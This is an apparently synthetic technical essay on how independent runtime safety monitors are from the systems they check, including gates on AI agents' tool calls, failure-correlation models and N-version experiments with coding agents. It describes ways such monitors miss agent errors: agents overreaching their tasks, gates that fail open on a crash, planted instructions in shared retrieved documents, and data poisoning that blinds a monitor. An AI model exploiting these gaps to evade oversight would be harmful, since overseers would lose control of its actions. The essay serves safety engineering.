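# Measuring the independence of runtime monitors from the systems they check

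## How runtime monitors work and what independence means

Runtime assurance lets engineers use a system that nobody can fully verify, even where its mistakes would do harm. They put a trusted component, the monitor, between the system and the world. The monitor checks what the system is about to do, and if the action is unsafe, it hands control to a simple fallback whose behaviour engineers have already certified. Aircraft, road vehicles and spacecraft use this design. More recently, developers have built versions for AI agents, which are language models that run commands, edit files and call other software.

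The safety case usually rests on multiplying how often the system errs by how often the monitor misses an error, which gives a very small rate of undetected errors. This calculation is valid only if the monitor misses this system's errors no more often than it missed the errors it was tested on. Engineers call that condition independence, but they also use the word for at least two other things.

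### The Simplex pattern

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) opens with this rescue because it includes every part of the method, with the pilot as the part that failed.

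First, the actor (here the pilot, elsewhere an autopilot or a neural network) proposes an action. The monitor then judges the proposal, the state of the system, or both. Finally, a switch allows the action or engages the fallback, and control can return to the actor once the danger has passed. In Hobbs and colleagues' notation, the mechanism takes the current state *x* and the desired input *u*<sub>des</sub> and outputs the actual input *u*<sub>act</sub>. Its first objective is to keep the system safe, and its second is to keep *u*<sub>act</sub> as close to *u*<sub>des</sub> as safety allows.

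The monitor has to check whether the fallback could still keep the system safe, not just whether the system is safe now. A car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, but braking can't prevent the crash. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the recoverable states as a set of states from which the fallback can keep the system inside that set forever. A common switching rule shrinks the set by a margin, which designers calculate from the fastest the state can change and the length of one time step. The fallback takes over as soon as the system leaves the smaller set.

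This arrangement of actor, monitor and fallback is called Simplex. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace it to work by Seto and colleagues in 1998 and to a 2001 paper by Lui Sha, who described the idea as "using simplicity to control complexity". According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to let engineers try out new controllers on safety-critical equipment, and update running ones, without risking the equipment. *S3A* (2012) lists early uses in remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and avionics.

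Runtime monitoring is attractive for machine learning because engineers can build the monitor without knowing how the actor works. Verifying the monitor gets no harder as the actor grows more complex, and engineers don't have to repeat the verification when they replace the actor. Assessing the actor directly looks like a poor alternative. In *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) found no broadly accepted way to determine the failure rate of a machine-learned component, while the aviation industry sets "extremely improbable" at one in a billion.

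If engineers can prove the monitor, the switch and the fallback correct, the guarantee holds for any actor, whether or not the monitor is independent of it. Independence matters once the monitor can be wrong, which happens more easily than the proofs imply. Hobbs and colleagues note that a guarantee derived from a model of the system no longer holds when the real system departs far enough from the model. Fenn and colleagues add that many monitors for unfamiliar inputs are themselves machine-learned.

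### The aircraft standard

ASTM International first codified the pattern for unmanned aircraft in 2017 as standard F3269. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), calls the actor the Complex Function. The term covers anything that has not gone through accepted aviation design assurance, from off-the-shelf parts to neural networks. The designer surrounds it with four kinds of trusted components: an Input Manager that checks incoming data, a Safety Monitor, a switch, and one or more fallbacks called Recovery Functions.

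Two limits govern the switching. If the aircraft crosses the outer limit, called the predefined bounds, the protection has failed. The inner limit is the trigger threshold, at which the monitor activates a Recovery Function, and the gap between the two limits gives that function room to act. The designer must also determine the region where the protection applies, which contains only the operating points at which some monitor can detect misbehaviour and some Recovery Function can keep the aircraft safe. The standard forbids relying on the system outside this region.

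Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the trusted components bounding a function need the assurance level that the function would otherwise have needed. Aviation grades these levels from A, the most demanding, to E. According to Fenn and colleagues, a typical allocation puts the monitor at level A and lets the conventional software it watches drop to level C.

ASTM also advises designers to set the trigger threshold so that the rate of needless interventions stays acceptable. None of the standard's numbered requirements covers how often the Complex Function and the Safety Monitor fail on the same occasion. Where a design has several monitors, they "may" use dissimilar methods and inputs, which in the standard's vocabulary makes this optional. Leaving out joint failures is reasonable for a monitor that engineers have verified over the whole region of use, but the value of a monitor with a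 miss rate depends on how often it fails when the Complex Function does.

### Gates on the actions of AI agents

The natural place to monitor a language-model agent is just before a tool call, the request by which the agent runs a command or changes a record. In *From Intent to Execution Grant*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this the execution boundary, the last point where anyone can deny a proposed action before it has an outside effect.

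Monitors differ mostly in what judges the agent's calls. The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) are small deterministic programs that take the tool's name, its arguments and the database state, and return "allow" or "reject". When a gate rejects a call, the agent is told why and may plan again. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), the gate can also send corrective feedback. If the agent uses up its retries, the gate permanently blocks the call and alerts a human.

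Anthropic uses a learned monitor in its coding agent, Claude Code, and has made it the default on several subscription plans. The monitor is a classifier that reads each proposed tool call together with the user's messages. Anthropic withholds the agent's own messages and tool outputs from the classifier, so the agent's explanations cannot sway the verdict.

These gates have the same structure as Simplex but lack its proofs. *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark for advice that language models give to industrial plants, applies the same separation and explicitly disclaims the formal guarantees. The gates also have a weaker fallback than an aircraft, whose recovery manoeuvre steers towards a state that engineers know to be safe. An agent's gate mostly refuses actions, and refusing the second half of a data migration may leave things worse than letting it finish. *Operational Hallucination and Safety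 Drift in AI Agents* (2026) treats the transfer of Simplex to such agents as an open question, because their failures come from deviations in probabilistic reasoning rather than hardware faults or explicit logic errors. A checker that is a second language model has probabilistic failures of its own, as *Soteria* (2026) notes of one such design.

### Misses, false alarms and the multiplication argument

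A demand is one situation in which the system must act correctly, such as one approach to high ground or one tool call. The operational profile is the probability distribution of the demands the system meets in use. Every failure rate depends on this profile, so a rate measured on one mix of demands may not hold on another.

A monitor misses when it admits an unsafe action and raises a false alarm when it rejects a safe one. These errors trade off against each other, as Anthropic's evaluation of its own classifier shows in a summary by the blog gu-log (2026). Adding a second stage to the classifier cut the false-alarm rate on 10,000 real tool calls from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the miss rate on 52 real cases of an agent overreaching from 6.6% to 17%. A miss rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because a monitor that rejected every action would never miss.

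A joint failure occurs when the actor errs and the monitor misses the error. Suppose an actor errs on 1 demand in 100, and testers find that the monitor misses 1 in 100 unsafe actions collected from other sources. If the monitor does equally well on this actor's errors, joint failures occur on 1/100 × 1/100 of demands, or 1 in 10,000. If it misses every error this actor makes, the rate is 1 in 100, the same as with no monitor.

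The exact relation needs no assumption:

P(joint failure) = P(actor errs) × P(monitor misses, given that the actor errs)

The multiplication argument replaces the last term with a miss rate measured elsewhere. This makes the result wrong by a factor of ρ, the coincident-failure ratio, which is the observed joint failure rate divided by the product of the two separate rates. ρ is 1 in the first case above and 100 in the second. It can also fall below 1 if the monitor is especially good at catching this actor's mistakes. The separate rates are identical in all these cases, so testing the actor and the monitor separately cannot show which case holds. Estimating ρ requires labelled examples of the actor's own errors.

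Anthropic's full classifier missed 17% of the real overreaching actions but only 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. This threefold gap does not by itself show dependence between the classifier and the agent, because the two sets contain different kinds of harm, and one kind may be harder for the classifier to recognise, whoever commits it. The 17% figure is also based on only about nine missed actions, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%.

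### Three meanings of independence

People who call a monitor independent may be referring to who built it. IEEE 1012, a standard for verification and validation, formally defines this organisational independence. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) summarises the standard as requiring the verifying organisation to be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. Such a team has less reason to approve a product without proper scrutiny and is less likely to inherit the developers' assumptions.

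Engineers of physical systems more often mean structural independence, where the monitor and the actor share no parts or inputs through which one fault could disable both. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a design without it, in which the monitor and the fallback run on the same operating system as everything else. A single fault in that system can crash both, even if they have been proven correct. *S3A* therefore moves them onto a separate chip. In *Challenges in High-Assurance Runtime Verification*, Goodloe describes a cheaper remedy from avionics, in which the monitor shares a processor with the software it watches but runs in its own partition, with guaranteed memory and time.

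Inputs are harder to separate than processors. A monitor that receives data after the actor's software has processed it inherits any fault in that processing. Giving the monitor its own sensors avoids this problem, but Fenn and colleagues cite an objection from Jha and colleagues that the actor's perception will surely be better equipped than the monitor's, so a separate monitor may detect less. The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* have a similar dependence. They read the state of the database in which the agent is working, and if a gate crashes, the software lets the agent's call proceed. A corrupted record that caused the agent to make an error and also crashed the gate would make both fail, even though the gate contains no language model and shares no code with one.

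The multiplication argument requires statistical independence, meaning that the joint failure rate equals the product of the separate rates (ρ = 1). Ghanem stresses that this is a property of a monitor-actor pair under a given operational profile. The same monitor may be independent of one actor and closely tied to another. A human reviewer can quickly lose independence by starting to read the machine's verdict before forming a view.

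Organisational and structural independence describe how people made and connected the components, while statistical independence concerns whether one component's failure on a demand changes the probability that the other fails too. The first two are evidence for the third because they remove some of the reasons for failing together. But separate teams with separate computers still tend to fail on the same cases, because some cases are hard for everyone. Ghanem argues that generative models weaken the evidence further, since two companies may satisfy every clause of IEEE 1012 while licensing the same model or training on the same public code. The argument is plausible but only partly tested. Ghanem cites measurements of correlated errors between pairs of generated programs and between models that judge other models, but labels as a hypothesis the larger claim that models which write, defend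 and attack software all fail together.

Shared parts don't reliably indicate dependent failures either. Two components may share a power supply and still have a ρ close to 1 if the supply almost never fails compared with everything else that can go wrong. A diagram of shared parts can identify possible sources of joint failure, but measuring how often they cause one requires failure data.

### Monitor against actor, and monitor against monitor

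A monitor may tend to miss the errors the actor makes. Many designs use several monitors, which adds a second kind of dependence, because two monitors may tend to miss the same errors. Each kind of dependence needs its own measurement.

To test whether two monitors are independent of each other, testers show both the same unsafe actions and count how many each misses and how many both miss. If each misses 10 out of 100, the expected number of joint misses is 1 for independent monitors and 10 for monitors that miss exactly the same actions.

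An actor is tested on the demands it receives, but a monitor can miss only when there is an unsafe action to admit. Testers therefore have to collect the actor's own errors and measure the monitor's miss rate on them. Following Ghanem, they then divide that rate by the monitor's miss rate on comparable unsafe actions from other sources, which gives ρ for that actor and monitor.

Monitors can do well in the first experiment and still do badly in the second. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of a general test set and both miss the same 1%, as independence predicts. Suppose also that each misses half of the errors this actor makes. Even if their misses are independent on those errors, both monitors will miss a quarter of them, 25 times the share they both missed on the test set.

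## Why separately built components fail on the same cases

Some demands are hard for any component to handle, and when one causes the actor to make a mistake, that mistake is often hard for the monitor to detect. Working at NASA, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) built a probability model of this effect in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They were studying several programs written to one specification, but the same mathematics applies to an actor and its monitor.

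### How shared difficulty produces joint failures

Let b(x) be the probability that the actor errs on demand x, and t(x) the probability that the monitor misses the error when the actor errs on x. Ghanem calls these the difficulty functions of the two components.

For a language model, which can respond differently each time, b(x) is the chance of an error on one run. A conventional program either always fails on x or never does, so its failure probability must be defined differently. Eckhardt and Lee treated each program as a random draw from all those that developers might have written. The probability of failure on x is then the share of those possible programs that get x wrong.

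Now assume that the actor and the monitor fail independently on any given demand. On demand x, both fail with probability b(x) × t(x). Averaging over the operational profile gives the overall rate:

P(joint failure) = E[b(X) t(X)]

The multiplication argument uses E[b] × E[t], the product of the two averages. The average of a product differs from the product of the averages by the covariance, which measures whether two quantities tend to be high on the same demands:

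P(joint failure) = E[b] E[t] + Cov(b, t)

Dividing by E[b] E[t] gives the coincident-failure ratio:

ρ = 1 + Cov(b, t) / (E[b] E[t])

Two components can fail independently on each demand and still have dependent failures overall. As Littlewood and Povyakalo explain in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system* (2012), if one component fails on a randomly chosen demand, that demand was probably difficult, so the other component is more likely to fail too.

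The covariance cannot be negative if b and t both rise with the same underlying difficulty. For any two demands drawn at random, the harder one has values of b and t at least as high as the easier one, so the difference in b multiplied by the difference in t is never negative. The average of this product is twice the covariance. The covariance is zero only in special cases, for example if the monitor's miss rate is the same on every demand. In Eckhardt and Lee's original setting, both programs come from the same pool, so b and t are the same function and the covariance is its variance. Any variation in difficulty then makes ρ greater than 1.

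A small number of hard demands can dominate the result. Suppose 95% of demands are ordinary and 5% are hard, with these failure probabilities:

| | Ordinary demands (95%) | Hard demands (5%) | Average over all demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor errs | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.0295 |
| Monitor misses an error | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.044 |
| Both fail | 0.0002 | 0.2 | 0.0102 |

Multiplying the actor's average error rate by the monitor's average miss rate gives 0.0013, but the true rate of joint failure is 0.0102, so ρ is about 7.9. If testers planted an unsafe action on every demand in a representative sample, they would correctly find that the monitor misses 4.4% of the planted actions. But about 68% of the actor's own errors occur on the hard demands, where the monitor misses half, so it misses 35% of the actor's errors overall.

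Assuming that the components fail independently on each demand can make the design look more reliable than it is. For example, a faulty sensor that feeds both components can make them fail together even on an easy demand, and the covariance term doesn't include these joint failures.

The model also describes averages over possible programs. Popov and Strigini (1998) point out in *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems* that it gives the expected behaviour of a randomly chosen pair, whereas an engineer has to assess one specific pair. That pair may be much better or much worse than the average.

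### Methods that find different demands hard

Eckhardt and Lee's model represents teams that work separately and choose their own methods. According to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, Littlewood and Miller's (1989) generalisation covers projects in which a design authority makes the teams use different methods. In this version, each method has its own difficulty function, and demands that are hard for one method may be easy for the other. The covariance can therefore be negative, and ρ can fall below 1.

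A second monitor for the actor in the example misses 5% of errors on ordinary demands and 1% on hard ones. Its average miss rate is 4.8%, slightly worse than the first monitor's. Multiplying that rate by the actor's average error rate gives a predicted joint failure rate of 0.0014 per demand, but the true rate is 0.0007, so ρ is about 0.48. The second monitor lets through about one-fifteenth as many of the actor's errors as the first, so an engineer who compared the two only on average miss rate would choose the wrong one.

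A monitor could behave like this if the actor made gross errors on hard demands, which a simple check catches easily, while the actor's rare errors on ordinary demands were subtle. To get this benefit, the monitor has to be better at catching errors on the demands where the actor is more likely to fail. A monitor that is equally good on all demands only brings ρ to 1.

Littlewood and Miller represented a development method as a sequence of decisions and showed that different decisions are likely to produce programs that behave differently. The argument also applies to hardware. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* extended an earlier model of redundant equipment whose chance of failure varies with the operating environment. Identical components tend to fail in the same harsh conditions, whereas components of different designs can, in theory, fail together less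 often than they would if their failures were independent.

Littlewood and Povyakalo call it "a moot point" whether anyone can achieve this in practice, and add that engineers who succeeded could probably never be certain they had done so for a particular pair. Using a different method is therefore a good reason to hope for a lower ρ, but it doesn't justify assuming a value below 1.

### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

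The classic test of independence used programs that all did the same job. A monitor does a different job from its actor, so the values of ρ from such experiments don't transfer directly, but the experiments still show whether separate development is enough to produce independence.

In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and a voting mechanism takes the majority output. Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed the technique in 1978 as a software counterpart to redundant hardware. If the versions fail independently, the probability of a wrong majority falls quickly as engineers add versions.

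*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tests that condition. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine each wrote a Pascal program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random cases and compared their outputs with those of a well-tested reference program.

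Each program was very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, including two on which eight failed. The paper's test statistic implies that if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 cases, a tenth of the number observed.

The tenfold excess understates the clustering, because a case on which eight programs failed counts only once. If each pair of programs is counted separately, the published data contain 4,550 joint failures, compared with about 128 expected under independence, for a pooled ρ of roughly 36. The excess varied widely between pairs. One Irvine program failed on all 323 of the cases where a particular Virginia program failed. Another Virginia program shared only 15 failures with the worst Irvine program, close to the 11 expected by chance.

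Many of the shared faults came from mistakes in geometry or numerical analysis. For example, more than one student tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also counts. One of the resulting programs failed 231 times, and another failed 37 times, always on cases where the first had also failed. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem they had found hardest, they gave similar answers, which fits the idea of shared difficulty.

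Knight and Leveson's second explanation is that compilers and testing may catch random slips more easily than common misconceptions, so the faults that survive are disproportionately the shared ones. If so, more testing could make each program more reliable but also increase the proportion of its remaining failures that coincide with another program's.

Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average failure rate from about 700 per million cases to about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have fallen to about 1.

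Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, blamed the dependence on a casual development process. They argued that the 200 screening tests were far too few and that the problem was too small to allow much diversity. They also cited their own later experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). The teams in that experiment removed 82 faults from six programs before acceptance, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

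In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson responded that the 200 cases only screened programs that the students had already tested. The programs also failed much less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The UCLA specification was longer and prescribed algorithms in detail, which left the programmers less room for diversity.

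Knight and Leveson's most important reply was that their critics had counted identical faults, which cannot establish independence. Independence is a property of failures, and programs can fail on the same input because of faults that look unrelated. Knight and Leveson also found no sign that the UCLA team had tested for statistical independence. A NASA group led by Eckhardt, which included Kelly, did run the test in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. It used 20 programs from four universities and 921,000 cases, and it also rejected independence.

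The reply is convincing on the statistics, but it leaves open whether better development would reduce the dependence. Knight and Leveson said that only a controlled comparison of development methods could settle that question, and nobody had carried one out. All the experiments in the dispute also used students and small programs.

Joseph separately objected that programs failing with different wrong answers should not count as failing together, because the voting mechanism can detect the disagreement. This objection is weaker for monitors that can only allow or reject an action, because two monitors that miss the same unsafe action have given the same wrong answer.

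Knight and Leveson could measure dependence because most of their programs failed dozens or hundreds of times in a million cases. Life-critical systems must fail far less often. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that at such low failure rates no experiment can justify an assumption of independence.

### Repeating the experiment with coding agents

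N-version programming was used mostly in safety-critical systems because writing several versions was expensive. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have begun experimenting with the idea again.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to five coding agents. The agents used 23 language models in total and wrote programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed a 200-case screening, and 27 of those programs made no mistakes in a million cases. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

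One program with 10,469 failures accounts for roughly three-quarters of the predicted coincidences, which makes this 3.7-fold excess look misleadingly mild next to the students' tenfold excess. Among the 21 programs that failed at all, 121 of the 210 possible pairs failed on exactly the same cases. Changing the agent or the programming language often made no difference, since 87 of those pairs came from different agents and 81 from different languages.

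Most of the failing programs made errors in two launch conditions that test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points. This is wrong when the points form an obtuse triangle, because a smaller circle can contain them. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. The specification is unclear about how to compare angles, which explains a smaller group of faults, but the circle fault looks like an ordinary error in geometry.

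Voting among three agent-written programs reduced the mean number of failures per million cases from 387 to 131, which Ron and colleagues present as strong evidence that the technique is useful. The reduction is only threefold, compared with about eighteenfold for the students' programs. If the agent-written programs had failed independently, voting would have reduced the mean to about 0.3. More than half of the individual programs had no failures, so an engineer who could identify one of those would gain nothing from voting. The study covers one specification and one program per configuration. The models' overlapping training data may have contributed to the dependence.

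*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers a much broader set of 224 programming-contest problems. Twelve models wrote solutions in five languages from three styles of prompt. Two solutions that fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests would be expected to share F₁F₂/T failures if they failed independently. On ordinary tests, an average of 65.9% of pairs shared significantly more failures than that. On edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, the average rose to 71.8%.

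The prediction treats all the tests as equally hard, which Nogueira and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. This hardly matters for reliability, since a joint failure does the same damage whether it comes from a hard test or from a quirk that two models share. It does matter for finding a remedy, because the excess joint failures could come from problems that any programmer would get wrong or from similarities between the models, and choosing more varied models would reduce only the second kind.

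Nogueira and colleagues also compared the actual improvement from voting with the improvement expected if the solutions failed independently. They counted a solution as reliable if it passed every test for its problem. Groups of three solutions achieved 43% of the expected improvement, and groups of five achieved 44%. When all the solutions came from the same model, the figures fell to 27% and 24%. Changing the prompt had little effect.

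Adding versions can even make a system less reliable. If more than half of all possible programs get a demand wrong, a larger group is more likely to outvote the correct answer. For this reason, Eckhardt and Lee asked whether there might be an optimal number of versions. In the new study, groups of five drawn from one pair of weak models were less reliable than their average member. The strongest model was 98% reliable alone, and no combination beat it.

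These figures come from self-contained problems of intermediate difficulty, and the study left out the largest models, so they may not hold for current systems or for larger software. Nogueira and colleagues argue that these clearly specified problems should favour independence, because real projects add ambiguous requirements, and several programs can implement the same wrong interpretation of them.

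They also inspected about 650 faulty solutions by hand to see why they failed. On one problem, 34 solutions showed 16 different patterns of failed tests, which made them look diverse. But most made the same mistake of relying on overall properties of a grid, such as its dimensions, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged. Two programs with the same flaw can therefore share few failures on a small set of tests and still fail together on demands that the tests did not include.

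## Shared causes in a design and how engineers score them

The experiments with separately written programs measured dependence by counting observed failures. Designers rarely have a record of failures, so they examine the design for anything the actor and the monitor share and ask whether one fault there could make both fail. In some industries, they then convert the answers into a numerical score.

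*Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) divides a common cause into a root cause and a coupling factor. Sand in a pipe can wear out a valve, but it wears out two valves together only if they are similar and sit on the same stretch of pipe. The sand is the root cause, and the shared position and design are the coupling factor. Engineers often can't remove a root cause such as bad weather, so they have to weaken the coupling instead.

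### Following one decision through the system

Suppose a delivery drone uses a neural network to choose a landing spot from camera images, and a monitor rejects any spot with a person on it.

If a network and its monitor use the same camera, low sun can wash out the image so that the network misses a person and the monitor fails to flag the error. A second camera of the same type protects against a broken lens but not against glare. Fenn and colleagues describe an alternative in which the monitor has its own sensor, which checks only for conditions known to degrade the network, such as poor light. This works if engineers already know which conditions those are. For an AI agent, the equivalent of the camera is a database record or web page that both the agent and its monitor read.

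Software then cleans the image and estimates where the drone is. If the estimate is two metres off, the network picks a spot that is occupied, while the monitor checks the wrong patch of ground and finds it clear. The dependence is subtler when the check uses the network's own estimate of its uncertainty. Some designs for road vehicles replace a network's output with a safe value whenever the network reports too much uncertainty. Fenn and colleagues point out that this doesn't help when the network is confidently wrong, which can happen with inputs unlike its training data.

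The specification is another shared input. If the requirements describe a person as someone standing upright, a network trained to meet them and a monitor verified against them may both accept a spot where a child is lying down. A formal proof would not reveal the problem, because it shows only that the monitor matches the requirements. Ghanem argues that no automatic check can settle whether a requirement is right, because each one compares the system with some stated property.

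Gaps in the actor's testing can also become gaps in the monitor. Engineers may choose the conditions for switching to the fallback while they are still developing the network, and Fenn and colleagues warn that this choice may be made with less rigour than the monitor requires. If nobody tested the drone over snow, the network may fail there and the monitor will have no instruction to intervene.

A learned monitor may have the same training data or base model as the actor. If the drone's training images contained few people under umbrellas, both networks may fail to recognise a person holding one. Attackers can also exploit this overlap. Ghanem cites research showing that poisoning the web-scale datasets behind large models is practical at modest cost. A planted pattern could then lead one model to write insecure code and its monitor to accept that code as normal.

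A power fault on a shared computer can stop both programs, which is dangerous if the drone keeps following its last command when the monitor stops sending output.

Finally, a correct veto has to take effect. Hauge and colleagues describe a shutdown during a fire in which several emergency valves closed too slowly. They all drew power from one hydraulic unit, which workers had recently overhauled, probably leaving air in the lines. The drone has a similar weakness if its fallback is to climb away and hover, because climbing and hovering use the same motors and battery as landing. A failing battery could cause the network's bad landing and also prevent the recovery, even if the monitor correctly vetoed the landing.

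### Where the learned component ends

In runtime assurance, designers draw a boundary around the actor and hold the components outside it, which are the monitor, switch and fallback, to a higher standard. Fenn and colleagues show that where this boundary falls matters a great deal for a machine-learned function, because the model usually comes with conventional software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs.

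The widest boundary contains the model, this surrounding software and the monitor, and gives them all the same assurance level. Developers might choose it because the software already does some of the monitor's work, such as rejecting missing or out-of-range values, and the monitor could use the cleaned data. But if the shared level is low, the monitor is no more trustworthy than the function it checks, and if it is high, developers must assure the whole learned function to the monitor's standard, which is the work that runtime assurance was supposed to avoid.

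A narrower boundary contains only the model. Some or all of the surrounding software then needs the same assurance as the monitor, so the drone's image-cleaning code would become safety-critical. Designers can also have a separately assured function perform the input checks that matter for safety and feed the actor, the monitor and the fallback, while routine steps such as rescaling the data stay with the model.

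Dividing the work still leaves a shared step. A fault in that step becomes less likely but can still reach every component. Giving the monitor the raw data instead would weaken the coupling, but the monitor and the actor may then lose synchronization, so that the monitor compares an output with input from the wrong moment.

Even with a well-placed boundary, a design whose monitor, switch and fallback need level A must meet three conditions under current practice, according to Fenn and colleagues. The learned function must itself reach at least level C, the monitor must detect all of the function's failure conditions in all operating conditions, and none of those failures may disable the monitor. Engineers could in principle meet the third condition by isolating the monitor, but Fenn and colleagues find it unclear whether anyone can meet the first two for a learned function.

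### What a change of vendor leaves shared

Teams that use one language model to check another often choose a monitor from a different vendor. Ghanem provides a way to examine how much this achieves by dividing the "generative substrate", which is everything upstream that shapes a model's errors, into six dimensions.

| Dimension | What the actor and monitor may share | After a change of vendor |
|---|---|---|
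| D1: Data provenance | Public code, documentation and vulnerability databases | Usually still shared |
| D2: Model lineage | Base weights, a common teacher model or an architecture | Partly shared |
| D3: Training procedure and vendor | Safety training and evaluation methods | Mostly separate |
| D4: Toolchain and context | Agent software, prompts, retrieval sources and scanners | Still shared |
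| D5: Verification method | Reliance on learned judgement rather than fixed rules or proofs | Still shared |
| D6: Basis of the check | The model's own expectations or the same written specification | Still shared |

Two vendors' models may still share some lineage if both vendors adapted the same base model or trained on the outputs of the same larger one. Whoever deploys the models controls the toolchain. If both models read the same retrieved document, a malicious instruction in that document can mislead both, whoever built them.

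Replacing the learned monitor with a deterministic tool changes D5. A tool that detects memory errors has no learned expectations about normal code, so it doesn't inherit a language model's blind spots. It covers only memory errors, though, so it won't flag a program that handles memory correctly but lets an unauthorized user delete an account.

Ghanem cites a study by Tihanyi and colleagues as evidence that vendor labels are a poor guide to independence. The study examined about 331,000 C programs written by nine models from several vendors. At least 62% of the programs were vulnerable, and the models made broadly the same errors. This is good evidence that models from different vendors make similar errors when writing code, but it doesn't show that one model would miss another's errors when reviewing it. Some of the similarity may also be because safe memory handling in C is hard for everyone.

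The six dimensions are an unweighted checklist of things to investigate, so engineers can't use them to tell whether a monitor from a new vendor with the old prompts is more independent than one from the old vendor with new prompts. Ghanem leaves that question to measurements of ρ. Where several monitors must approve an action, engineers can also use a list of shared causes to find the smallest number of faults that would authorise a bad action. This number is the structural cut.

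### Qualitative tests for cars and aircraft

Car and aircraft makers have reason to look for shared causes, because their standards let them relax the requirements on one component if another is independent enough of it.

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, allows designers to split a safety requirement between two elements. In one permitted split, the monitor meets the highest level, D, and the actor needs only ordinary quality management. To justify the split, designers carry out a dependent failure analysis, looking for common causes, which disable both elements, and cascading failures, in which one element's failure causes the other to fail. Ruling out cascading failures establishes what the standard calls freedom from interference, and independence also requires ruling out common causes. Separate memory for the drone's monitor would help establish freedom from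 interference by preventing a malfunctioning network from corrupting the monitor, but the shared camera would remain a possible common cause of failure.

ARP4754A, the aviation industry's guidance on developing aircraft and their systems, focuses more on mistakes made during development. Functional independence means that two functions are different enough to make a shared error in their requirements unlikely. For example, an aircraft can slow on the runway with wheel brakes or reverse thrust, and an error in the requirements for one won't necessarily appear in the other. Development independence concerns the hardware and software that implement the functions. Two teams that write different programs from the same requirements may achieve development independence without functional independence.

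Fenn and colleagues explain that a primary system at level A and a backup at level C can together meet a level A requirement if they are sufficiently independent. They suggest reversing the two levels when the primary system is machine-learned. Designers who have already used an argument from independence to lower the requirement on a whole system can't use it again for a component inside that system.

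In the drone, functional independence would address the faulty description of a person, and the search for cascades would address the runaway network. Neither approach produces an estimate of ρ. Knight and Leveson's students worked separately and their programs still did not fail independently, but a reviewer could accept a monitor built by a separate team without asking where its training images came from.

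### The beta factor

When engineers know about a shared part, they can model it directly as a component whose failure disables everything that relies on it. Hauge and colleagues recommend this for the hydraulic unit. Engineers often represent the remaining common causes with a single number. According to *Towards an Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems* (Govardhan Rao, 2026), the most widely adopted method is the beta-factor model, which Fleming introduced in the nuclear industry in 1974.

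The model applies to redundant channels, meaning units that can each perform the same safety function. It divides each channel's failure rate λ into two parts:

common-cause failure rate = βλ

independent failure rate = (1 − β)λ

In Fleming's example, each of two diesel generators fails at a rate of 0.001 per hour, and operating data from American nuclear plants give a β of 0.133. Common causes therefore disable both generators at 0.000133 per hour, and each fails on its own at 0.000867 per hour.

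The same reasoning works for failures per demand. Suppose each of two channels fails with probability p = 0.001 and β is 0.1:

P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)² = 0.0001 + 0.0000008

If the channels were independent, both would fail on one demand in a million. The model predicts about one in 10,000, a hundred times as often, and nearly all of these joint failures come from common causes.

The same β can give very different values of ρ. In this example ρ is about 100, but if each channel failed on one demand in ten, a β of 0.1 would give a ρ of only 1.8. For a given β, ρ rises as the channels become more reliable, even though joint failures become rarer.

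In the basic model, a common cause disables every channel, so a third channel adds almost nothing. Some engineers soften this assumption. The British gas engineers' institution, IGEM, publishes a table that multiplies β by 0.4 if any one of three channels is enough for safety, and by 0.3 for one of four, but it warns that such factors are "not based on any empirical data".

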